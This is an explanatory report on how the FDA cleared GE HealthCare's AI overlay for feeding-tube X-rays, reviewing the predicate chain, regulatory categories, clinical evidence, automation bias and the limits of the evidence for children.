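The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and this algorithm is in class II, the middle one. US law automatically puts any device that was not on sale before May 28, 1976, in class III, so a new type of device starts there however low its risk. A class III device needs premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

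Companies can avoid premarket approval in two main ways, according to the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). If nothing comparable is on the market, a company can ask the FDA to create a new category in a lower class, which the agency calls De Novo classification. If something comparable exists, the company can apply for 510(k) clearance:

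1. The company chooses a predicate device, an earlier product that is legally on sale and does not need premarket approval.
2. It shows that the new device has the same intended use.
3. It describes the technical differences and shows, usually with test results, that they raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.
4. The FDA reviews the application, can put it on hold to demand more data, and decides whether the two devices are substantially equivalent.

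The FDA can also move a whole type of device down a class. Ridley reports in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* that the agency did so for programs that look for breast cancer on mammograms and for lung nodules or tooth decay on X-rays.

Clearance is a narrower finding than approval. In its letter to GE HealthCare, the FDA allows the company to market the algorithm but says it has not determined whether the algorithm complies with other legal requirements. The FDA also cites a regulation that bars companies from presenting clearance as official approval of a device, so this software is correctly described as "FDA-cleared," not "FDA-approved."

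### How alike the two algorithms are

| | Feeding-tube algorithm (2026) | Breathing-tube algorithm (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Body area | Chest, lungs and stomach | Chest and lungs |
| Images | Frontal chest and abdominal X-rays | Frontal chest X-rays |
| Structures marked | Tube, tip, side port, airways, diaphragm | Tube, tip, carina |
| Measurement | None | Distance from tip to carina |
| Patients | Adults and children | Adult-sized patients |
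| First machine | AMX Navigate | Optima XR240amx |
| Sensitivity for the tube | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Specificity for the tube | 97.5% | 100% |

The two are similar as software. Both run on the X-ray machine, use a neural network to find a tube on a frontal X-ray, and show their marks first to bedside staff and then to the radiologist.

The intended use is also the same, almost word for word, which is to provide automated tools for processing and analysing radiological images. This wording comes from the FDA's own definition of the category and is so general that nearly any fixed AI program for medical images could match it. The two algorithms differ in their indications for use, a separate statement that describes what the software does and for which patients.

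Dropping the measurement removes one possible source of error, but adding children and the abdomen creates others, and the older algorithm provides no evidence about either addition. GE HealthCare concludes in its summary that the new software brings no "new potential safety risks" but doesn't explain why this holds for newborns. The clinical problem also differs, because a feeding tube's whole course matters.

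GE HealthCare also states that the new algorithm performs as well as the old one. For detecting a tube, the sensitivities are almost identical, and the new algorithm's specificity is slightly lower. The figures for locating the tube can't be compared. The copy of the 2021 file on Innolitics gives a "success rate (DICE)" of 0.9881, whereas the figure of about 0.91 for feeding tubes is a mean Dice score. The success rate is probably the share of images that passed some minimum Dice score, because the rate and its confidence interval exactly fit 332 successes in 336 images. GE HealthCare doesn't give that minimum.

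The older summary also gives less detail about its test, describing the number of images only as "sufficient". The intervals suggest that the algorithm missed two of about 340 images with a breathing tube. The 2026 summary at least gives the total number of images, the number of sites and the age range.

### A line back to heart ultrasound

The breathing-tube algorithm needed a predicate of its own. GE HealthCare chose version 13.0 of QLAB, the Philips program for heart ultrasound, and Philips had in turn compared that version with an earlier one. The line runs back like this:

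| FDA decision | Product | What it outlines |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GE HealthCare, K253502 | Feeding tube on an X-ray |
| October 2021 | GE HealthCare, K211161 | Breathing tube on an X-ray |
| December 2019 | Philips QLAB 13.0, K191647 | Right ventricle on an ultrasound image |
| June 2018 | Philips QLAB, K181264 | Left heart chambers on an ultrasound image |

The biggest change came in 2021, from software that measures a heart chamber on ultrasound to software that measures a plastic tube on an X-ray. GE HealthCare argued that this difference did not affect safety, because both programs use deep learning to identify and then measure a structure, and trained professionals use the results.

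Philips did no clinical testing to support the 2019 clearance, according to the clearance's file on Innolitics. It compared the program's results with those of an older method and found errors below 15% in the volume of the filled right ventricle. It also cited a published study that compared the program's volumes with MRI. The 2018 version went through an outside reviewer and was cleared 24 days after the application arrived, according to the FDA's record. Software in the feeding-tube algorithm's category isn't eligible for outside review.

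GE HealthCare tested the new algorithm on X-rays of feeding tubes, so the long line of predicates doesn't make its results less accurate. It does show how little a comparison with a predicate can establish. An error of 15% in the volume of a heart chamber can't be used to work out how many millimetres off a mark for a feeding tube's tip may be. GE HealthCare had to set its own passing criteria for that, which are unpublished.

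### Image processing, triage and detection

The FDA classified the feeding-tube algorithm under 21 CFR 892.2050, the regulation for medical image management and processing, and gave it the product code QIH, which covers automated image-processing software. The regulation began as a rule for picture archives, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) still lists it under picture archiving and communications systems (PACS).

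The FDA can set extra requirements, called "special controls", for a particular type of Class II device, on top of general rules such as those on labelling and manufacturing. For image processing, the special controls are only voluntary technical standards: DICOM, the JPEG image format and a test pattern from a society of film and television engineers. None of them covers how accurately software finds anything in an image.

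The categories for triage and for detecting disease demand much more:

| Category | What the software does | Evidence in the FDA's requirements | GE HealthCare's algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing (892.2050, code QIH) | Processes, outlines or measures | No specific accuracy test | Breathing tube, feeding tube |
| Triage (892.2080, code QFM) | Flags urgent images without marking a location on the original | Effective triage, an AUC above 0.95, enough cases from important subgroups | Pneumothorax, 2019 |
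| Detection and diagnosis (892.2090, code QBS) | Finds, marks and characterises disease | More accurate reading by the intended users, accuracy of the software alone, enough cases from important subgroups | Pneumothorax, 2023 |

The 0.95 threshold comes from the definition of the triage code in the FDA's *Product Classification*. Meeting the requirement for more accurate reading usually takes a study in which clinicians read the same images with and without the software.

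FDA reviewers can still ask for accuracy data on image-processing software, and GE HealthCare supplied some. But the category's rules do not require results for newborns, a minimum number of misplaced tubes or a study with clinicians. The public summary includes none of these, which the rules allow.

If the algorithm had flagged tubes as misplaced, the FDA would probably have put it in one of the stricter categories. GE HealthCare would then have needed many more X-rays of misplaced tubes, which are hard to collect. This may be one reason the software leaves the clinician to judge whether a tube is misplaced, but that is a guess based on the rules. Avoiding wrong judgments is enough reason by itself.

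### The suite's earlier clearances

The suite began in the triage category. In August 2019, the FDA cleared the first version, which checked for pneumothorax, after comparing it with HealthPNX, a similar program from Zebra Medical Vision. According to Innolitics' *Critical Care Suite*, GE HealthCare tested it on 804 chest X-rays, 376 of which showed a pneumothorax. Its AUC was 0.96, just above the threshold, which HealthPNX also met. It found 96% of the large pneumothoraces but only 75% of the small ones. Overall sensitivity was 84%, compared with 93% for HealthPNX, at about the same specificity. The FDA found the two programs substantially equivalent.

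GE HealthCare didn't measure whether radiologists read the flagged X-rays sooner. It showed that the software did not slow the transfer of images to PACS, which took 42 seconds on average. From two earlier studies, it estimated that X-rays without effective prioritisation wait an average of about seven to nine hours for a report, and it argued that flagging would shorten that wait.

The first version gave radiographers at the bedside only a message on the machine, 15 minutes after the examination, listing the cases the software had prioritised. According to the file, nobody was to base a clinical decision on that message. The tube algorithms instead showed their marks at the bedside immediately.

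Hospitals could get the breathing-tube algorithm before the FDA cleared it. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears GE Healthcare's x-ray AI for endotracheal tube placement* reports that GE HealthCare began distributing version 2.0 in November 2020 under the agency's temporary guidance for imaging during the COVID-19 pandemic. The FDA cleared the software on October 29, 2021, which allowed the company to continue selling it outside the emergency.

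Version 2.1, which the FDA cleared in May 2023, moved the pneumothorax algorithm into the detection and diagnosis category. The algorithm could now mark the suspected area and show a confidence level. Its predicate was BoneView, a program that finds fractures. Innolitics' *Critical Care Suite with Pneumothorax Detection AI Algorithm* again lists 804 test images and the same sensitivity of 84.3%, so GE HealthCare probably reused its 2019 test set. The summary's breakdown of 544 images from GE machines and 264 from others adds up to 808, not 804.

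The stricter category led to a study in which ten clinicians, including radiologists, other doctors and nurse practitioners, assessed 400 of the X-rays with and without the software. Their average AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.91 with it. Most of the gain came from the non-radiologists. The radiologists improved by 2.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

Brusco (2023) reported GE HealthCare's announcement of version 2.1 six months after the FDA's decision, so the seven-month gap for the feeding-tube algorithm is not unusual for this company.

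### Who may use it, and for what

The indications for use set three limits on the feeding-tube algorithm:

- Users must be radiologists, or licensed professionals trained to place feeding tubes or assess their position independently.
- Nobody should rely on the software alone to make or confirm a diagnosis, or use it instead of a full evaluation of the patient.
- A qualified professional still has to review the X-ray.

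A nurse with the right training can qualify to use the software, but a radiographer usually wouldn't, so the hospital has to decide who may act on the software's marks.

A doctor who sees a highlighted tube ending below the diaphragm should still check the original image before allowing anyone to feed the patient. GE HealthCare may not advertise the software as a replacement for that check. The FDA regulates what companies sell and claim, but generally not how doctors practise. A hospital that let staff start feeding based on the overlay alone would be ignoring the product's instructions, and the FDA might never find out.

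These limits are stricter than those in the 2019 clearance of the Cortrak 2 guidance system, which let staff confirm a tube's position with the device itself. From the start, GE HealthCare's indications have ruled out relying on the AI alone.

### Updating a fixed algorithm

The FDA's *Product Classification* excludes adaptive algorithms, which keep learning during use, from product code QIH, so the code covers only AI that stays fixed after release. GE HealthCare can still retrain the network and release a new version, but it may need a new clearance first.

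FDA guidance on software changes separates updates roughly by their effect on patients. If GE HealthCare fixes a security flaw or a bug so that the software works as originally specified, it can normally document the change and release it. Retraining the network to find more side ports would normally require another 510(k) application, because the new version could also miss tips that the old one found or start marking ribs by mistake, which could significantly affect safety.

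Another application could take months. The FDA took about five and a half months to review the feeding-tube algorithm, six for version 2.1 and six for QLAB 13.0. These times include any periods when the company was answering the FDA's questions.

A predetermined change control plan could avoid some of this delay, but the FDA authorised none for this algorithm. For example, GE HealthCare could have proposed to retrain the network on new types of tube and release the result only if it found at least 95% of the tips in a fixed set of test images. (This plan is hypothetical.)

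In June 2026, the agency added 21 CFR 892.2055 to its regulations, a category for machine-learning software that has such plans and takes measurements from medical images. The category dates from a February 2023 decision on a Caption Health program that calculates how much blood the heart pumps with each beat.

The FDA's requirements are stricter than those for ordinary image processing. According to the Federal Register, the test images must include enough cases from important subgroups to give separate results for each. For a feeding-tube algorithm, newborns would be an obvious subgroup. The labelling must also describe when the software may fail, include a version history, and explain how the company will inform users of changes.

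GE HealthCare's algorithm, in its present form, probably doesn't fit the new category, since it takes no measurements. A tool that measured the distance from the tube's tip to the diaphragm would fit better.

GE HealthCare has to review and document every change to the algorithm, with or without a plan. In its 2026 letter, the FDA bases this requirement on its Quality Management System Regulation, which draws on the international standard ISO 13485. In its letters for the 2021 and 2023 versions, the agency referred to its older quality rules.

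### Criticism and the exemption petition

Radiologists have criticised how little clinical evidence supports many AI devices. The Radiological Society of North America wrote in a letter to the FDA that prospective clinical trials, which follow patients from the start, remain relatively scarce (RSNA, 2026). Developers have trained most imaging models only on stored data. Many radiology practices also find that software works less well on their own patients than they expected, and systems for monitoring devices after release are underdeveloped.

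GE HealthCare's files fit this description, as none of its four summaries describes a trial in which staff used the software while treating patients. The "clinical tests" in the feeding-tube summary compared the software's results with experts' markings on stored X-rays. Only the summary for version 2.1 gives results for clinicians working with the software.

RSNA also warned that AI can fail silently, missing a finding without visibly breaking down. Failing to mark a side port would be an example.

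Lighter review of this kind of software can be reasonably defended. A clinician has to read the X-ray anyway, so a wrong mark doesn't lead directly to a wrong decision. Misplaced tubes are also rare, so a trial large enough to show fewer injuries would be slow and expensive. But a study in which clinicians read a few hundred stored X-rays, as they did for version 2.1, would still be feasible.

Some companies think the FDA demands too much. On October 22, 2025, Harrison.ai, which develops AI for radiology, petitioned the agency to exempt certain products from 510(k) review, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The exemption would have let companies that already had a clearance launch more detection or triage software without a new one, if they monitored the software after release, published information about it and trained its users.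 In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that regulation is why AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. It also says the country may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

Harrison.ai would benefit from the exemption, and regulation is unlikely to be the only reason some hospitals don't use radiology AI. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. Hospitals therefore have many products to choose from, and cost and doubts about the benefit probably also deter them.

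The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026, and its reply also defended the review process. Over several years, the agency had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of detection or diagnosis software. In each case, the reasons included problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had clearance for similar software, so earlier clearance did not guarantee good testing. Carey's account doesn't cover image-processing software, so it can't show how closely the FDA examined GE HealthCare's application.

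The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice when such software went wrong. A doctor often doesn't know the true diagnosis at the time, and in breast screening it may take a biopsy to find out. This is a problem for the limits on the feeding-tube algorithm, which rely on a professional to catch its errors. The problem is smaller here because a feeding tube's course, unlike the nature of a breast lump, is usually visible on the X-ray, but it remains for hard-to-read images, where a doctor would most want help.

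The petition didn't cover regulation 892.2050, so the feeding-tube algorithm would have needed clearance whether or not the FDA granted it. The exemption could have let new pneumothorax software similar to GE HealthCare's skip FDA review.

RSNA opposed the exemption but considers the current rules too rigid. It argues that fixed algorithms can lose accuracy as patients, equipment and working methods change, and that companies need a controlled way to update them. It wants the FDA to require change control plans and clear version histories. It also proposes that radiologists and hospitals, as well as manufacturers, report declining performance directly to the agency.

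In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The request has little direct bearing on GE HealthCare's algorithm, which marks structures on an existing X-ray, but it could matter for general radiology models that write reports and answer questions about tubes.

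## What happens when clinicians use such software

No published account of clinicians using version 3.0 has been found. Coverage from November 2026, including in Imaging Technology News, describes how the software should help at the bedside but gives no results from hospitals. The closest evidence comes from a Glasgow study of another company's feeding-tube software and a study of GE HealthCare's algorithm for breathing tubes.

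### Feed or do not feed

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (Drozdov, Dixon and colleagues, 2023) tested whether software could help junior doctors decide if a feeding tube was safe to use. The British company Bering paid the salaries of three of the researchers and later won UK approval for BraveNGT, a product based on this research.

The team first trained its neural networks to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays, using about 1.13 million images from 14 hospital sites around Glasgow. It then trained them further on 90% of a set of 7,081 X-rays, which three radiologists had sorted into 4,100 with correctly placed tubes, 2,500 with tubes misplaced outside the airways and 481 with tubes in the airways. The set had far more airway cases than the Taiwanese or Philadelphia groups had. The software gives a probability for each of the three categories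 but doesn't mark the tube.

On 355 test X-rays, the software found 19 of the 24 tubes in the airways and wrongly reported five others there. All five false alarms were in patients whose surgeons had pulled the stomach up into the chest. The software was worse at recognising tubes that stopped too high. It classed 47 of 121 misplaced tubes as satisfactory, although all 47 needed to go only 1 to 3 cm deeper.

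Five junior emergency doctors, with two to five years of experience, looked at a separate set of 335 X-rays and decided from each image whether to feed the patient. The tube was correctly placed in 196 of the X-rays, misplaced outside the airways in 114 and in the airways in 25. A month later the doctors saw the same images in a new order, with the software's three probabilities above each one, and decided again. The majority view of three radiologists served as the ground truth.

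| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 69% | 78% |
| Agreement with the radiologists (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Agreement among the doctors (kappa) | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Safe tubes judged unsafe | 65 | 46 |
| Tubes in the airways judged safe | 5 | 0 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The radiologists' average agreement with each other was 0.87, so the junior doctors remained well short of them even with help. The measures in the first two rows of the table both improved, but their values don't quite fit together. For a yes-or-no decision on these images, a kappa of 0.53 should correspond to roughly 77% correct decisions, not 69%, so the team probably calculated the two figures in different ways.

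The last row matters most for safety, but it is based on only 25 images. The improvement in agreement with the radiologists was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). Because every doctor read the images without AI first, some of the gain could come from practice.

The software alone had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 83% on these images, or about 79% correct overall. The doctors with AI therefore did about as well as the software alone. They may have largely adopted its answers, both right and wrong.

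The test also differed from ordinary work. About four in ten tubes were unsafe, compared with one in twenty at the Korean hospital, so the doctors had more reason to be suspicious. They couldn't adjust the images as they would on a radiology workstation, which may have made unaided reading harder. The bigger difference for GE HealthCare's product is that the Glasgow doctors were given something close to a judgment of whether the tube was safe, while GE HealthCare's users get marks on the image and have to make that judgment themselves.

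This is an early result, and nobody seems to have followed it up for feeding tubes. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues lists 12 studies of enteric-tube software, and only the Glasgow study has a result for doctors using it. *Radiological Confirmation of Enteral Feeding Tube Placement Before Initiating Enteral Nutrition*, another 2026 review, cites the Glasgow study as evidence that AI may help junior doctors, but concludes that the evidence does not support AI as a standalone check.

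### GE HealthCare's breathing-tube algorithm

The closest test of GE HealthCare's own software with clinicians involved breathing tubes rather than feeding tubes. Novak, Ather and colleagues recruited 18 clinicians from six specialties at four NHS hospitals for *Evaluation of the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image interpretation*. Each clinician classified the position of the breathing tube on 400 X-rays unaided, then did so again at least four weeks later with the company's Critical Care Suite.

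Clinicians' accuracy rose from 73.6% to 77.4% when they read X-rays with an overlay from GE HealthCare. The gain was larger for critically misplaced tubes, the ones most likely to harm the patient, where accuracy rose from 79.3% to 89.0%.

The result may not apply to feeding tubes, because the software gives no measurement for them. The study defined a breathing tube's correct position by the distance from its tip to the carina. The breathing-tube algorithm reports that distance, so clinicians who trusted it had little else to assess.

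### A hospital trial in Taiwan

Reader studies can't show whether patients do better. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* describes a trial in Taiwan that may show this, although it tests software from National Taiwan University Hospital, not GE HealthCare's. The trial is due to run from January 2026 to December 2027 in 18 intensive care units at three hospitals, with 10,900 adult patients in total. The researchers assign whole units at random, so doctors in some units see the software's results while doctors in the others work as usual. The software checks for misplaced feeding tubes, misplaced breathing tubes and pneumothorax, and sends text messages about abnormal findings.

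The main outcome is death in hospital from any cause, which the researchers hope to reduce from 28% to 25%. That looks very optimistic. It would mean about 164 fewer deaths among the 5,450 patients in the AI group. If 3% of those patients had a feeding tube in the airways, that would also be about 164 people, and nearly all such tubes are found before feeding anyway. Breathing tubes and pneumothorax add more cases, but probably not enough to reach that target.

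The researchers recognise the problem and say they may switch the main outcome to one closer to the software's task, such as how long it takes to detect a misplaced tube. That would be a more realistic target and would also show whether alerts lead busy staff to act sooner.

### What intensive care staff wanted

The study by Thieme and colleagues at University College London Hospitals (UCLH) asked staff what kind of help they would use. The lead researcher shadowed a junior doctor for four shifts. The 15 people interviewed were six intensive care doctors, two stroke doctors, four intensive care nurses and three reporting radiographers, who interpret X-rays as well as taking them. They discussed five ideas:

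- an alert to clinicians about a misplaced tube,
- moving misplaced tubes up the radiology reading list,
- a check for errors in a doctor's written assessment,
- an overlay of the tube, its tip and the landmarks,
- an automatically written report.

Staff valued the alert, the reading list and the error check most, because these could directly catch a dangerous tube. The researchers summarise the overlay, the idea closest to GE HealthCare's product, as "nice to have". Doctors said feeding tubes and landmarks such as the diaphragm were usually easy to find, but they thought an overlay could give junior colleagues more confidence and help them fill in the hospital's checklist faster.

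Several clinicians thought an overlay would be most useful on difficult images, for example when a patient has multiple tubes, fluid around the lungs or unusual anatomy. But software is also more likely to fail on those images, and doctors will find its mistakes hardest to notice there.

The interviews partly support the case for the overlay. In a junior doctor's audit, only 83% of the completed checklists had an answer to every question. The same doctor described a senior colleague who saw that the tip appeared to be below the diaphragm but did not trace the tube down from the carina. The tube had gone through the lung. A highlighted line might have drawn that colleague's attention to the route, although an error check would have done so more forcefully.

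Staff wanted help as early as possible, preferably when the radiographer takes the image. One reporting radiographer called this "the crucial point", because a report may come two days later, after the patient has already been fed. GE HealthCare's software provides its marks at this stage. Reporting radiographers also wanted any overlay on a separate image, so that it wouldn't distract them from other findings, and GE HealthCare's software puts its marks on a separate copy.

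Staff mainly feared over-reliance on the software. Two junior doctors worried that they or their colleagues would become "lazy" if it wrote the report, and one thought some might not open the X-ray at all on a busy night. Others doubted that an inexperienced doctor would dare to overrule the software. Staff also worried about losing the skill of reading X-rays, or never acquiring it. One doctor suggested that clinicians should record their own answer before seeing the software's, which would protect their skills but save less time.

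These are opinions from staff at one hospital about software they were asked to imagine, and people often can't predict how they will use a working product. But experiments support the fear of over-reliance.

### Trusting wrong output and ignoring right output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

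| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions. The size of the effect probably doesn't apply to ordinary practice, since the researchers planted the errors and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust.

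Warnings may not stop clinicians from following incorrect AI advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, experts included, did so even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, found smaller effects. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. Students improved by 4.4 points on average across all images, but got 3.4 points worse on images that showed disease or injury. Nearly all feeding tube images are normal, so software could likewise make doctors more accurate on average while making them worse at spotting the few dangerously placed tubes.

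More confidence doesn't prove better reading either. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why trainee radiologists changed their answers on mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The Glasgow doctors also reported more confidence with AI, which could reflect better decisions or reassurance.

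Clinicians can also make the opposite error and ignore the software when it is right. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, one X-ray showed a skin fold that looked like the edge of a collapsed lung, and some junior radiographers insisted it was a pneumothorax even with the AI's help. False alarms make this error more likely. A stroke doctor at UCLH predicted that if the software wrongly contradicted ten assessments in a row, people would click through its alerts without reading them. An intensive care doctor there already ignored the automatic interpretations printed on heart tracings because they were often wrong.

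GE HealthCare's overlay could lead to both errors. In a hypothetical case, a feeding tube stops in the lower oesophagus, where the spine hides its end, and the software marks the tip 4 cm too low, just under the diaphragm. A tired doctor sees a highlighted line that runs down the midline past the carina and ends below the diaphragm, and approves feeding.

The doctor might catch this by comparing the mark with the image underneath, a more direct check than is possible for a suggested rating on a mammogram. Thieme and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong AI results misled radiologists who had been right without them. In that experiment, a box around the suspicious area reduced these errors. Marking the image may therefore be safer than giving only a result, as long as the doctor looks at the original X-ray.

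In GE HealthCare's test, the algorithm missed 6.9% of side ports, and a missed side port leaves no mark for the doctor to check. Suppose 5% of side ports are too high, an assumption based on the share of unsafe tubes in the Korean study. Then about three or four of every 1,000 X-rays that show a side port would have one that is too high and that the overlay doesn't mark. The simplest protection is to know which type of tube the patient has, which the nurse who inserted it can say. If the tube has a side port and the overlay doesn't show one, the doctor should look for it on the X-ray.

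GE HealthCare's software raises no alarm, so doctors can ignore its marks by not opening the marked copy of the X-ray. This avoids alert fatigue, but a doctor could miss a correct mark on a tube in the lung, especially if earlier overlays with missing tips or side ports had discouraged them from looking.

### How much time the marks could save

Feeding can't start until an authorized person confirms the tube's position, so the software's early marks save time only if that person looks at the X-ray sooner because of them.

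At the Korean hospital studied by Park and colleagues, the average delays between inserting a tube and confirming its position add up to about 107 minutes. The overlay could save up to that much time for a misplaced tube if it let staff spot the problem at once, replace the tube and take another X-ray before the radiographer left. But only about 5% of the tubes there were unsafe, so the saving would average about five minutes across all patients. Patients with safely placed tubes would wait as long as before, unless a doctor happened to be at the bedside.

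Intensive care doctors at UCLH already try to review these X-rays as soon as they can. The overlay might make their first look more reliable without making it earlier.

One doctor estimated that software could save 50 minutes a day, but only if nurses could start feeding based on its result alone. That would make the software responsible for the decision, which a reporting radiographer said would be illegal in the UK. GE HealthCare's instructions also rule it out.

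Changing who may confirm a tube's position could save more time than the software. At UCLH, intensive care nurses place most of the tubes but have no access to PACS. The radiographers who take the X-rays often notice a misplaced tube straight away, but many aren't allowed to issue the report. One interviewee described a national programme to train every radiographer in England who takes these X-rays to decide whether feeding is safe. If a hospital gave them that authority, a trained person would be at the machine for every X-ray, and the overlay could serve as a second check.

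### The 57% claim

GE HealthCare has published a much more impressive figure for its pneumothorax algorithm. When it announced version 2.1 in 2023, the company claimed a 57% reduction in the time to report a pneumothorax that needed action. The announcement's footnote cites an abstract from the Radiological Society of North America's 2022 meeting, which is weaker evidence than a full paper. The announcement doesn't give the number of patients or the starting time, or describe the comparison.

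The meeting took place before the FDA cleared version 2.1 in May 2023, so the study probably used an earlier version of the algorithm. If so, the 57% result is for software that flagged urgent cases but did not have the new overlay.

A percentage cut is also hard to interpret if the original wait is unknown. A 57% cut would shorten an eight-hour wait by more than four and a half hours, but a 30-minute wait by only 17 minutes.

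The figure shouldn't be applied to feeding tubes, because the feeding-tube algorithm can't flag misplaced tubes for earlier reading. Even if it could, a faster radiology report would make little difference in an intensive care unit like UCLH's, where doctors don't wait for the report.

Such software would matter more on UCLH's stroke wards, where junior doctors aren't allowed to confirm a tube's position from the X-ray themselves and need a senior colleague or the official report. The stroke doctors interviewed liked the idea of moving X-rays that show misplaced tubes up the reading list. But other patients would then wait longer, because triage "just reallocates existing capacity", as one reporting radiographer put it.

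### Children

The evidence is thinnest for children, the group that version 3.0 adds. Of the 12 enteric-tube studies in the 2026 review, nine used only adults' images, one did not report ages, and two tested their software on newborns. Neither newborn study, one by Henderson and colleagues and the other by Yi and colleagues, tested whether software could recognise a misplaced tube. Yi and colleagues' software scored 0.80 out of 1 for tracing all tubes and lines combined.

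Some evidence on breathing tubes is encouraging. *Current and emerging artificial intelligence applications in chest imaging*, an overview of AI for children, describes an algorithm that Kao and colleagues tested on 1,344 X-rays of newborns. It detected the tube with an AUC of 0.94 and marked the tip to within 1.9 mm on average. But a breathing tube has a short, fairly straight course and, unlike a feeding tube, doesn't have to be followed through the abdomen.

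Newborns also have tubes and lines that adults don't. Doctors can pass a thin line through the navel into a vein or an artery. The arterial line first runs down into the pelvis and then up the aorta, beside the spine, where software could misidentify it as a feeding tube. In babies born with a blind-ending oesophagus, doctors may deliberately leave a suction tube in the upper part. On an overlay, that tube would look like a feeding tube that had stopped too early. The clinician has to know what the tube is for because the overlay can't show it.

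Whole-body images of newborns, or babygrams, include the stomach, so the tip of a feeding tube is less likely to lie outside the picture. But everything in them appears smaller than in an image of just the chest. If software shrinks a babygram 40 cm wide to 512 pixels across, a tube 2 mm thick is only two or three pixels wide. The same tube would be about seven pixels wide in a 15 cm chest image shrunk to the same pixel width. GE HealthCare has not published the image size its algorithm uses or separate results for babygrams.

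Clearer marks could spare children some radiation, a benefit that matters less for adults, because staff who can see the tube well on the first X-ray may not need a second. No study has measured this for feeding tubes. The Glasgow study excluded patients under 16, the breathing-tube study at the four NHS hospitals used adults' X-rays, and the Taiwanese trial enrols only adults, so none of them can show how doctors and nurses would use such software for a child.
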